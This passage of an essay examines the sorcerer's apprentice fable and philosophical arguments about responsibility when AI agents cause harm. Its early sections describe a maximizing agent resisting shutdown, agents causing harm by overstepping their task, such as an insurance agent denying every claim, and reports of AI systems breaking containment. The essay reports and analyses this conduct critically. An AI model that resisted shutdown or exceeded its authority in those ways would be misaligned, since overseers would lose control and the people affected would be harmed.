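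Wiener also explained why experts might leave an essential condition out of their instructions. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used atomic weapons, so a machine that decides when to launch them would have to learn from war games. But generals, admirals and missile manufacturers have a professional interest in assuming that a country could survive such a war. If they design the game, many of them will "forget to mention that the son should survive". In this example the incomplete wish has an organizational cause. Wiener wanted a person to stay involved and be able to take over from the machine, and he warned that failsafe devices do little against a danger nobody has recognized.

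By October 1964, the image was familiar enough to open a feature in the business magazine Fortune. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) began with Frankenstein's monster and the apprentice "who almost drowned his world".

### The broom as a calculation

Nate Soares described the broom mathematically in a talk at Google that he published in 2017. He then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that worked on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Soares imagined that Mickey Mouse programs the broom with a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. The score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is not. The broom then takes the action with the highest expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities.

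If *p* is the probability that the cauldron is full, the expected score is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron but puts the probability that it is full at only 0.99, because the cauldron might have a slow leak. If the broom stops now, its expected score is 0.99. If another bucket would raise the probability to 0.999, fetching it adds 0.009 to the expected score, so the broom fetches it. The next bucket might raise the probability to 0.9999, which adds only 0.0009 but is still better than stopping. Water on the floor doesn't lower the broom's score, because Mickey gave the flood no score. The broom therefore has no reason to stop as long as another bucket helps at all.

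If Mickey subtracted 0.001 for every extra bucket, the first would still raise the score by 0.008, but the second would lower it by 0.0001, so the broom would stop. But Mickey would have to think of the penalty beforehand, and Soares pointed out that a full list of what Mickey cares about would be very long. An off switch doesn't solve the problem by itself. If Mickey switches the broom off when *p* is 0.99, the score stays at 0.99. If the broom can keep him away from the switch and fetch another bucket, the score rises to 0.999, so it has a reason to resist him even without malice or a wish to survive.

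Soares's example traces the harm to the utility function, and so to whoever wrote it. Mickey is both developer and user, which makes responsibility easy to assign. A commercial AI agent may be built by a developer at one company and take instructions from a clerk at another. Developers also train today's agents on examples and feedback instead of writing a function like Mickey's, so an investigator may find no line of code where the missing penalty should have been. The calculation shows how a modest goal can lead to extreme behavior in a system that maximizes, but whether a particular agent works that way has to be tested.

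In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell made a related point about the danger of giving a machine the wrong objective. He used the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then found that he could not eat. Midas's wish is bad from the start, whereas Mickey wants something sensible and the broom still causes a flood. Russell mainly criticized what he called the standard model of AI, the practice of building machines to optimize a fixed objective that people supply, rather than the people who choose bad objectives. He proposed machines that are uncertain what people want and therefore have a reason to ask, and to let people switch them off. Midas is an odd illustration for this argument, because the story is about one king's foolish wish and Russell was criticizing the habit of a whole profession.

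### The genies of 2026

When companies began giving AI agents access to email, bank accounts and code, misread wishes became a practical problem. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), computer scientist Barath Raghavan and computer security writer Bruce Schneier proposed a way to measure it. Their coefficient, a pun on the Gini coefficient for inequality, is the gap between what a user asked an AI to do and what the AI did, judged by how a reasonable person would have understood the request.

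The proposed test would cover two kinds of failure, though a single botched task can involve both. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, takes a request literally and does the wrong thing. For example, when told to deal with spam calls, it changes the user's phone number. A "golem" genie does what the user intended but harms other people in the process. When told to buy a concert ticket, it poses as millions of buyers and crowds out the other fans. The test would offer agents tempting shortcuts, including in tasks that no one can complete honestly, and would give more weight to failures that cause more harm. Testers would also run the same model with different harnesses, the software that gives it tools and sets its limits. The test is still a proposal, and there are no scores yet for any agent.

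Raghavan and Schneier also suggest that users should answer for the plain intent of a request, and that if an agent betrays its reasonable meaning, that is "the AI's misbehavior, not the user's". By this rule, the clerk who told an agent to clear the backlog is not to blame for the denied claims. Chris Heinz, a reader of Schneier's blog, strongly disagreed. He commented that a construction company that builds a bridge from unreliable steel can't defend itself by saying it didn't intend the bridge to collapse.

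Both positions seem right about different people. The builder in Heinz's example chose the steel, but the clerk's employer chose the agent, and "user" can mean either the clerk or her employer. Calling the denials the AI's misbehavior also doesn't settle who has to pay the claimants. The coefficient itself may be more useful here than the legal rule. If published tests showed that an agent often closes files by denying claims, neither its developer nor the insurer that bought it could say it was unaware of the risk. An insurer that then used the agent without safeguards might be reckless as the Model Penal Code defines it.

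EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a software developer's reply, places the mistake earlier, in giving an agent wide authority without supervision. In its example, an agent asked to repair a scroll bar should find the cause, offer a choice between changing three lines on one page and changing a layout that eleven pages share, and wait for approval. The reply is a little unfair to Raghavan and Schneier, who also want to find out which limits keep an agent under control. But it shifts attention from the wording of the request to whoever gave the agent access, often the deployer. The developer admits that it is difficult to separate harmless decisions from those that need approval.

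In September, Raghavan and Schneier (2026), who originated the coefficient, returned to the old stories in *AIs as Modern Genies*. The paper describes Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the golem of Prague as warnings against hubris, the belief that one can control the world by describing what one wants. Raghavan and Schneier see the same belief in kings, generals, industrialists and chief executives, and argue that AI lets such people get their wish faster and with fewer others having to agree. One example is an AI insurance agent that clears a backlog by denying every claim.

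The July essay excuses a person who makes a reasonable request, while the September essay accuses people who command powerful forces of hubris. The two are consistent if the accusation applies to those with power over others, such as the executive who replaced the claims department, and not to the clerk. Raghavan and Schneier suggest this reading when they write of people who make wishes on behalf of others. They also note that laws, unions, standards, courts and public opinion eventually shaped earlier technologies, usually after preventable damage. Genie stories contain none of these institutions, so the essay cannot draw its remedies from the stories.

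*The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, says Goethe's poem "captures the current state of AI alignment". The commentary pairs the apprentice's cry for help with reports from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot that their AIs had broken out of containment. The poem fits each of these cases fairly well, but it does not help explain why four companies had the same trouble. The technology may behave the same way everywhere, or the companies may share a structural cause, such as competition that leaves too little time for testing.

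De Backer (2026), in *When the flooding cannot be stopped*, says that a year earlier he had feared, like everyone else, that the spirits would turn on those who summoned them. He now thinks the problem is the apprentice, by which he means the people who run AI companies. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in an essay for the industry to slow down. De Backer found that the essay described outside evaluators who report, companies that coordinate and governments that mediate, but gave nobody the power to say no. In his version of the story, the apprentice still remembers the stopping word. Companies can already switch their systems off, he argues, but the people who could do so would lose the most from it.

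De Backer blames the apprentice, yet much of his evidence is structural. Amodei wanted American companies to extend their lead over authoritarian countries so that they could slow down and still be ahead, which De Backer compares to reaching for the axe. A company in that position is responding to rivals, and no outside body can make it stop. De Backer's complaint is that the choice is the company's alone, so a company that stopped voluntarily would not refute him. He also points out that an Anthropic researcher had just resigned in protest, while nobody resigns in Goethe's poem. Treating a company as one apprentice hides the disagreement inside it about what it is doing.

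In *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence*, Petar Radanliev (2026) examined figures including Talos, the artificial guardian of Greek myth, and the golem. For each he asked what authority people had delegated, how they could interrupt it, and where it failed. He concluded that responsibility stays with human actors and institutions. This follows largely from his definition of moral agency, which requires an understanding of norms that he says artificial systems lack, so the myths illustrate the conclusion more than they support it. His conclusion rules out blaming the machine, but it does not help anyone decide whether the clerk, the insurer or the developer is responsible.

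### Who is missing from the fable

The story of the sorcerer's apprentice shows how harm can happen without malice or malfunction. The broom fetches water for a bath, as the apprentice ordered, but he can't make it stop. The story gives readers a reason to ask, before starting an agent, how they would stop it.

But the story has only one commander and one command. It has no rivals or regulators, no employer setting a deadline, and no vendor who sold the apprentice the broom. In the claims case, any of these may have contributed more to the denials than the clerk's three-word command did. Someone who approaches the case with the fable in mind will look for the person who gave the command, and the clerk is also the easiest person to find.

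Most versions also have a master who comes back. De Backer sees a trace of this figure in President Trump's remark that the only guardrails AI needs are a strong and smart president. Wiener and Soares give no reason to expect a rescue. Wiener argues that the right spell may exist and still come too late, and in Soares's version the broom scores better if it prevents Mickey from stopping it.

Writers can make the sorcerer stand for a society, as Marx and Engels did, or the apprentice for an industry. This lets the story include structural causes, but because one character represents thousands of people, the story cannot show the difference between the engineer who objected and the executive who overruled her.

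The fable can explain loss of control without showing everyone who might be responsible. Wiener used the apprentice in 1960 to explain delay, and Soares used the broom to explain maximization. Neither explanation needed an employer or a regulator. When Wiener wanted to discuss blame, he turned to firing squads and Eichmann. Leaving out the employer and the regulator is a problem when an essay uses the fable to draw a lesson about hubris or name a culprit, because they may also be to blame.

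Even as an explanation of lost control, the fable is incomplete. The apprentice couldn't stop the broom because he had forgotten a word, and readers don't expect a further reason, but in a company there usually is one. The staff may never have learned the stop command because training cost money, or the vendor may have left it out of the manual. Wiener's bottle factory ran for six months too long, and finding out why would mean asking who saw the sales figures and whether they were afraid to show them to the owner.

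## Arguments about individual blame when a machine learns

Goethe's apprentice works alone, but most technology comes from organizations where hundreds of people share the work. The political scientist Dennis Thompson named the difficulty this creates in a 1980 article, "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials: The Problem of Many Hands". Writers on computer ethics later applied it to software. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create another difficulty, because they may do things none of their makers could have predicted.

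### Many hands

Thompson was writing about government, where one official drafts a policy, another approves it and several more carry it out. The problem comes from a short argument:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew, or should have known, of the risk.
2. When many people each contribute a little, it can happen that none of them controls the outcome or sees enough of it to know the risk.
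3. A serious and avoidable harm can therefore occur for which no individual deserves blame.

Suppose that in the claims case the developer's testers skipped bulk decisions because the sales staff had described a tool for single claims. The sales staff did not know about the insurer's backlog, and the clerk assumed that somebody had tested the agent on work like hers. Each assumption was reasonable, but together they left thousands of claims to a system that had not been tested on bulk decisions. Reinhart's *The many-hands and many-causes problems* describes a related problem of many causes, in which a complicated project does harm through a combination of factors that nobody anticipated.

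Thompson assigned blame by asking what each official had caused, known and been free to refuse. Blaming whoever is at the top is unfair, he argued, if that person had no way of knowing what went on below, and blaming the whole group treats those who objected like those who pushed the plan through. An official who carries out a harmful policy can't excuse himself by saying that a colleague would have done it anyway.

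This way of asking weakens the second premise, because a small contribution doesn't always go with little knowledge. If five managers each approve a system they know nobody has tested, each is reckless, regardless of how many others approved it. But this doesn't resolve cases in which everyone acted reasonably. A commentary from the New England Board of Higher Education (NEBHE) warns that when a group or a system is at fault, looking for a single culprit can obscure serious problems and turn one person into a scapegoat.

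AI agents can increase the number of people who contribute to a harm. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes RentAHuman, a website where agents hire people for physical errands. One listing was for bringing a cold Pepsi to a man at the door of a Barcelona club at 19:30. That errand was harmless, but a worker who delivers a package for an agent may know just as little about its purpose. Krook fears that an agent could divide a crime among workers who each know about only one part of it.

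### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum listed "many hands" as the first of four barriers to accountability in computing. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), including Nissenbaum, revisited the same four barriers for machine learning.

The second barrier is the "bug". Developers can avoid responsibility by describing software errors as unavoidable, but a developer who expects errors has a reason to test for them and limit the damage. The third is blaming the computer as though it were a moral actor, as when a bank employee tells a customer that the system turned down his loan. The fourth, which Nissenbaum called ownership without liability, is that software companies claim the rights of owners while denying responsibility for what their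 products do.

At least three of these barriers are habits and business practices, which people could change. Nissenbaum was also asking why nobody answers for a harm, which is a separate question from whether anybody deserves blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* counts her among the writers who think focusing only on legal liability overlooks answerability. In the claims case, a license that protects the developer from lawsuits would give it less reason to explain itself, even if its engineers had been plainly careless.

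### Matthias's responsibility gap

Blaming a bug is harder to dismiss as an excuse when a machine learns by trial and error. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, pointed out that such a machine has to make mistakes in order to improve, so its errors are part of how it works.

Matthias began with ordinary machines. A manufacturer hands over control of a device by giving the operator a manual that explains what it will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that. Matthias argued that when people lack control, they also lack responsibility. He imagined a technician on Earth steering a vehicle across Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, neither the technician nor anyone else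 is to blame, and society bears the loss.

Matthias then supposed that the vehicle steers itself and learns. It stores video images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. If it falls into a hole now, the technician gave no command. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the machine relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. The general argument runs as follows:

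1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is in use.
3. Its manufacturer and its operator therefore cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So neither of them has enough control over it.
5. So neither of them is responsible for what it does, and nobody else is either.

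Matthias thought that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

The weakest step is from the third line to the fourth, as Matthias's own example of an office elevator shows. The elevator learns from the building's traffic, and one day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular wait. But Matthias grants that the manufacturer might be able to prove that the elevator will eventually reach the lowest average waiting time, which would require knowing a good deal about how it behaves. The manufacturer could also expect an elevator that experiments to strand a passenger sometimes, and could limit how long anyone waits.

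The second premise fits today's AI agents only loosely. Developers usually finish training a model before they release it, so the agent in the claims case may have learned nothing at the insurer. It could still surprise everyone because, as Matthias also noted, nobody can look inside a neural network and read what it has or hasn't learned, so people can only test it and watch what it does.

Matthias later looked for ways to close the gap. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he proposed five criteria for treating machines as responsible in a purely legal sense. By 2023 he had turned to corporate power, telling The Irish Times that society has to confront large technology companies, such as Apple and Google, and wealthy people "who can afford to ignore every rule" to close the gap.

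### Sparrow's argument about weapons

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to war in his 2007 article "Killer Robots". He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked who would be responsible for this war crime.

1. An army may use a weapon only if somebody can justly take the blame when it kills people unlawfully.
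2. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army that the weapon might choose wrong targets.
3. The commanding officer is not to blame, because the officer's orders did not determine which target the weapon chose.
4. The weapon is not to blame, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
5. Armies should therefore not use such weapons.

Matthias expected societies to keep using learning machines despite the gap, whereas Sparrow treated it as a reason not to use them. A critic can attack Sparrow's third premise by comparing the aircraft to artillery. Officers fire shells knowing that some will go astray, and we hold them responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow replied that this comparison becomes less fair the more the weapon really chooses for itself. His reply is stronger for a weapon that has behaved well for years than for one that its commander has already seen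 attack surrendering people.

### Four gaps in one case

Matthias and Sparrow wrote mainly about culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that AI can threaten four kinds of responsibility, each for different reasons.

| Gap | What is missing | Where it could open in the claims case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the wrong | Nobody could reasonably have expected mass denials |
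| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons and actions to one another | The clerk cannot tell a claimant why the agent said no |
| Public accountability | Public bodies that can explain their actions to a public forum | A state benefits office uses the same agent, and its contractor keeps the workings secret |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to fulfill it | The developer's engineers think only about speed and accuracy |

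One of these gaps can exist without another. Suppose the insurer's manager knew that nobody had tested the agent and used it anyway, and the agent kept no record of its reasons. The manager is culpable because he was reckless, but there is a gap in moral accountability because nobody can explain to a claimant why the agent refused her. Suppose instead that the agent records every step and the insurer gives each claimant a full explanation, but no reasonable person would have expected the failure. Nobody is then culpable, even though moral accountability is intact. The new chief executive from the earlier example can close the gap in active responsibility by assigning someone to check the agent's decisions, but this doesn't change who was culpable before she arrived.

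Public accountability in this sense concerns public agencies, so the gap would not arise for a private insurer. Bovens's wider definition of accountability would cover the insurer if a court or regulator could question it.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci noted that bureaucracies and companies produced a gap in culpability before learning machines existed, because many people contribute to each outcome. They gave automated driving as an example of how AI makes the gap worse. One car may depend on a driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, data from thousands of other drivers, and agencies that set standards, regulate traffic and license drivers. They argued that the gap matters because people who can regularly escape blame have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to receive compensation. They proposed designing the whole arrangement of people and machines to follow the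 relevant human reasons and suit human abilities, which they called meaningful human control. They warned against relying on a single technical or legal fix. For example, a system that explains its decisions might help a clerk answer a claimant but would not make the clerk's manager care about the answer.

### Tracing blame to an earlier decision

A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash. We still blame him because he could decide earlier whether to drink or drive. Philosophers call this tracing, and it is a direct reply to Matthias. Even if nobody could control the agent once it was running, somebody at the insurer decided to let it close claims without a trial run.

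Matthias partly conceded the point in a footnote, saying that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. He added that there might have been no safe alternative to sell. This matters in his example of a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted that it would sometimes tell a healthy patient that he had one. Such a patient is harmed, and the harm can be traced to the designers' choice. But that choice may have been right, since missing a cancer is worse and there was no expert to ask.

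Tracing therefore justifies blaming someone only if the earlier decision was a fault, given what the person could have known then. The insurer could have tried the agent on fifty old claims or kept its human staff for another month. Sometimes a committee made the earlier decision, and the problem of many hands then applies to that decision too.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Another reply to Matthias is that a person can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular event. A dog's owner doesn't know whom the dog will bite, but if it has bitten two visitors, he knows enough to keep it on a leash. On this view, a manufacturer can be blamed for a learning machine's mistake if it knew the machine made mistakes of that sort.

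It is hard to decide how broadly to describe the kind of harm someone should have foreseen. "AI systems make mistakes" is so broad that anyone who used one would count as having foreseen every harm it did, while nobody could foresee something as narrow as "The agent will deny every claim on Thursday night." A useful description would have helped someone identify a precaution. "An agent with a bulk goal may take the quickest action that counts as finishing" is useful because someone who foresaw this could have made denial slower or required approval for it.

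Whether anyone is to blame also depends on when the harm happens. Krook thinks that if a user gives an agent a lawful task and the agent commits a crime to complete it, neither the user nor the developer may be responsible under present ideas, since neither could predict the crime. He proposes strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge. A risk becomes common knowledge as reports of it accumulate, so the first insurer whose agent denied every claim might have an excuse, but the tenth would not. Such gaps in responsibility therefore tend to close with experience, though a new model that fails in unfamiliar ways could reopen them.

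### Taking responsibility without fault

Some philosophers accept that there may be nobody to blame but argue that somebody should still take responsibility. Bernard Williams gave the classic example of a truck driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel differently from a bystander, and we would think badly of him if he shrugged and said it wasn't his fault.

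Trystan Goetze (2022) applied this idea to computing. He argued that designers are morally entangled with the systems they build, much as parents are with what their children do, and should take responsibility for harm even when they don't deserve blame. In a survey of the debate in *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) describe Daniel Tigard as a defender of corrective responsibility, a forward-looking kind concerned with putting things right.

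Both proposals require more than money. In "The Monkey's Paw" the firm pays the dead man's parents but disclaims all responsibility, whereas Goetze's designers would have to take responsibility for what happened. The proposals work best when the person taking responsibility has the power to repair the harm. A junior engineer can apologize for the claims agent but cannot reopen any files. Her employer makes her a scapegoat if it encourages the apology so that claimants stop asking about management.

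### Gaps that may be worth accepting

In 2016 John Danaher, a philosopher of law, warned of a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for harm a robot caused but no suitable person exists. In their frustration, they may punish the wrong person. But in a 2022 article on tragic choices, he argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some decisions, such as which of two patients gets the last ventilator, wrong somebody whatever one chooses, and the person who decides may carry the guilt for years. If a machine made the choice and nobody bore the blame, a person would be spared that guilt.

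Danaher's argument covers only decisions with no good option. The insurer could have paid every valid claim, so its denials were not tragic in his sense. His proposal also comes close to the behavior Wiener suspected in the gadget worshiper, who hands a dangerous decision to a device to escape responsibility for it. If a hospital used a machine to allocate ventilators, people would still have to justify the rules for choosing who gets one.

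Others would make the machine itself answerable. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) compare AI agents to ships. Under maritime law, a court can seize and sell a ship to pay for harm it has done, even when its owner is out of reach, and nobody thinks the ship is conscious. The proposal is mainly for agents with no owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers after its owner dies. Seizing the agent's money would compensate victims without showing that anybody deserved blame. The insurer's agent has an owner, so the claimants don't need this remedy.

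### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, has tried to trace responsibility through the whole life of an AI system. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, he rejects the idea that a machine's learning breaks the link between people and what the machine does.

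1. Every machine learning system starts from an objective that a human chose.
2. People also choose its training data, where to use it, what to ask of it and how to watch over it.
3. Everything it produces therefore traces back to human decisions.
4. A person's responsibility depends on how specific their intention was and on whether they could foresee the category of harm.
5. So there is always somebody responsible, and what remains is to work out the shares.

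Hilbert divides the decisions into five layers, numbered from zero. Applied to the claims case, they look like this:

- Layer 0 is the objective. The developer, with its investors' money, trained the model to predict the next word in a text.
- Layer 1 is training. The developer selected the data and the feedback that shaped the model's behavior, and left out bulk decisions.
- Layer 2 is deployment. The insurer gave the agent authority to close claims and set no limit on denials.
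- Layer 3 is the user's instruction. The clerk told the agent to clear the backlog.
- Layer 4 is later care. Somebody should have looked at the first results and stopped the agent.

Hilbert uses a die to explain how someone can be responsible for an outcome they couldn't predict. The manufacturer of a one-sided die knows how it will land, while the manufacturer of a fair six-sided die chooses only the odds. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row would cause damage. Hilbert puts the chance of this at 0.01 percent, which is about right for five sixes, but the chance for five of any number is (1/6)⁴, or about 0.08 percent. Either way, the manufacturer can calculate the risk, and a clear warning might move responsibility to the person who keeps rolling. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The developer chose the process that makes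 some words likely, though not the words a user receives.

He then asks three questions at each layer. Was the decision this party's own, and how specific was the intention behind it? Did the decision contribute to the harm, and was that kind of harm foreseeable? What share of responsibility follows? In the claims case, the objective of predicting words has little to do with insurance, so little responsibility falls on Layer 0. The insurer's decision to let the agent deny claims without limit was closer to the harm and easier to change, which suggests a larger share for Layer 2. The clerk's share is smaller because she intended only to have the claims decided.

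Hilbert thinks the chain would break only if a system could replace its objective with one not derived from any human goal, which he says no existing system can do. When developers let one model grade another during training, the chain becomes longer but still begins with a person. He also admits that courts will struggle to divide responsibility among several suppliers, prove fault inside an opaque model, deal with harms that appear only after release, and act quickly enough.

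Hilbert's argument is convincing about causes but less so about blame. The cancer program traces back to human decisions at every layer, but each of those decisions may have been reasonable. Hilbert can respond that his scale runs from purpose down to negligence and, in civil law, to strict liability. But if nobody was negligent, the chain of decisions leads only to someone who may have to pay, and the gap in culpability that worried Matthias remains. Hilbert has a better answer in cases like the insurer's, where somebody ignored a foreseeable category of harm and hopes to blame the machine.

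The layers also leave little room for structural causes. Hilbert describes how competitive pressure leads AI companies to release systems and learn from the failures, and he sensibly concludes that they should take more care after release and compensate victims quickly. But a missing regulation is nobody's intention, so it has no layer of its own. Layer 4 is also less clear than the others. His table assigns responsibility for later care to users and operators, while elsewhere he says that the company that deploys a system must monitor it. In the claims case, this difference would determine whether the clerk or the insurer should have been monitoring the system.

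Hilbert discloses that he has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, and he thanks a lawyer who represents people suing these companies. These ties are a reason to check his account of the court cases carefully, but his argument about layers should be judged on its merits.

### An impossibility theorem

Hilbert expects courts to divide responsibility into shares in most cases. Where they cannot separate the contributions, he notes, the law can hold each party liable for the whole harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that for some groups of people and AI agents no acceptable division exists. They begin with four axioms, which are conditions that any fair division should meet:

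- Attributability. A person or agent has a share only if their action changed the probability of the outcome.
- The foreseeability bound. Nobody's share is larger than the probability of that type of outcome, given what they did and what they knew.
- Non-vacuity. At least one share is above some minimum, so that responsibility doesn't dissolve into crumbs.
- Completeness. The shares add up to 1, with nothing left over.

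The theorem concerns loops in which humans and AI agents respond to one another, as when a doctor corrects a diagnostic program and the program adjusts its next suggestion. For each AI agent, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent does things its human supervisor would not approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. If *a* is the lowest of these products, they argue, nobody in the loop can foresee some outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*. By the foreseeability bound, nobody's share of responsibility can exceed 1 − *a* either.

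If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). Attributability gives everyone outside the loop a share of zero, because the outcomes in question depend only on its members. Completeness requires a total of 1. The conditions therefore contradict each other whenever

*n*(1 − *a*) < 1, which is the same as *a* > 1 − 1/*n*.

For a loop of three, the limit on *a* is about 0.667. In an invented hospital example, *a* is 0.175, so the shares can easily add up to 1. In an invented trading firm, *a* is 0.621, and the largest possible total is 3 × 0.379, or 1.137. If the trading agents become more independent and *a* rises to 0.7, the largest possible total falls to 0.9, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The proof does not use non-vacuity. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they note that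 this tests whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes any real system.

A critic should reject the foreseeability bound. Imagine a man who puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger. He knows the chance of killing her is one in six. If she dies, then under the bound he bears at most one-sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else can bear the other five-sixths, so completeness fails even with one human being, no loop and no machine. Yet almost everyone would call him fully responsible. The probability of a harm is different from the amount of blame someone deserves for it. We blame people for running a risk they had no right to run, even when the harm was improbable.

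Tibebu and Shemtaga support the bound with the principle that "ought implies can" and the tort principle that a defendant should pay in proportion to the probability that he caused the harm. Neither is enough to justify the bound. The man could have put the gun down, which is all that "ought implies can" requires. The tort principle is for cases where nobody knows who caused an injury, but the person who caused this one is known.

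The cap of 1 − *a* is also doubtful, because it treats uncertainty about what an agent will do as uncertainty about the outcome. Samuel could not predict his checkers program's moves, but once it had practiced enough, he could expect it to win. An insurer might not know how an agent will process claims and still be nearly certain that it will deny too many.

The proof also leaves out an executive who bought the agents and then never touched them, although she is the first person one would look for when tracing responsibility. She is outside the loop, and the model assigns her no share of the outcomes in question. One could also give up completeness, as Matthias did for the first Mars vehicle when he said that nobody was responsible for its loss and that society should bear the cost.

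The claims agent ran overnight without anyone correcting it, so there was no loop and the theorem does not apply. If the insurer added a reviewer and the agent adapted to her corrections, the two would form a loop with a limit of 0.5. It would be odd to conclude that hiring the reviewer had made responsibility harder to assign. For groups above the limit, Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest assigning responsibility to coalitions of members instead of dividing it among individuals, and they leave the method to a later paper.

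## Arguments about blaming organizations and social structures

Blaming a group instead of its members makes sense only if a group can be responsible for something in its own right. Philosophers including Peter French, Philip Pettit and Christian List argue that some groups can. French argued in 1979 that a corporation's decision structure, which consists of an organization chart and rules about what counts as company policy, turns the acts of employees into acts of the company. Pettit and List based an argument on votes in which a group reaches a decision that most of its members oppose.

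### A committee that overrules its own majority

Suppose the developer in the claims case has a three-person committee that releases a system only if the tests and the monitoring plans are both adequate. The members judge one system as follows.

| Member | Tests adequate? | Monitoring adequate? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

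If the committee votes directly on release, it rejects release by two votes to one. If it votes on each condition and then applies its rule, both conditions pass by two votes to one and the committee releases the system, although B and C think it should not. List calls this second method the premise-based procedure. A committee has a reason to use it, because a direct vote would leave the committee on record as finding both the tests and the monitoring adequate but refusing a release that its own rule required.

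*Group Responsibility* (List 2019) gives a more extreme case. Three judges must decide whether a defendant did something, whether his contract forbade it, and whether the contract was valid. Each judge answers no to one question and yes to the other two, and no two judges answer no to the same question. Every judge therefore thinks the defendant is not liable, but a majority answers yes to each question, so he is liable under the premise-based procedure. If the developer's committee added a third condition, such as staff training, it could release a system that none of its members wanted to release.

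Suppose the agent then denies thousands of valid claims because the tests never covered bulk decisions. A supported the release. B opposed it, but the tests would not have been approved without his vote. C was right about the tests, but the release also needed her vote for the monitoring. Any of the three could have stopped the system by changing one vote.

Whether B and C are culpable depends on how they reached their judgments. B was negligent if he approved the tests without checking which tasks they covered. C did nothing wrong in approving the monitoring plan if it was sound. But both could see from the count that two of the three members thought the system was not ready, and either could have said so. The person who wrote the committee's rules may also be at fault for not giving members a final vote on the release. According to List, individuals can share responsibility for what a group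 does by carrying out its decisions, authorizing them, or designing the organization.

In a larger committee, sometimes no single vote makes a difference. If all five members vote to approve the tests, each can say that the tests would have been approved anyway, even a member who knew they were inadequate. List suggests a better criterion, on which an act contributes to a result if it is a necessary part of some set of acts sufficient for that result. Any three votes are enough to approve the tests, and each of the five votes is a necessary part of some group of three, so all five members contributed. This supports Thompson's view that an official can't excuse himself by saying that a colleague would have done the same.

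### Whether a company can deserve blame

The committee vote shows that a group's decision can differ from its members' decisions, but not that the group deserves blame. If all three members judged carefully but relied on misleading evidence, it is hard to say what the company did wrong either.

List makes a similar point about the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but no court held anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List denies that the company must be responsible merely because otherwise nobody would be. Unfortunately, some harms may involve less blame than their severity would suggest. In his example, an unforeseeable flow of pedestrians through a town center causes a stampede. If nobody was careless, then nobody is to blame, and blaming the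 crowd would be no better than blaming a person in it.

He therefore proposes three conditions for an agent to be responsible for a choice. The agent must be able to judge right from wrong and act on that judgment, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and control the choice. A company can usually find out the likely effects of its products at least as well as a person can. It may also control the choice, as when a board considers a safer plan and rejects it. Whether it can make moral judgments depends on its procedures.

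The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that talking about a group's beliefs was only an indirect way of talking about its members' beliefs. The committee vote is a good reply to him, because "the committee decided to release the system" does not mean that most members were in favor. List also argues that economists and political scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with beliefs and goals, which gives us some reason to think that they really are agents. This argument is less convincing, because he admits that such explanations are somewhat simplistic, and his definition of an agent is broad enough to include a thermostat. The case for blaming companies must therefore rest mostly on the condition about moral judgment.

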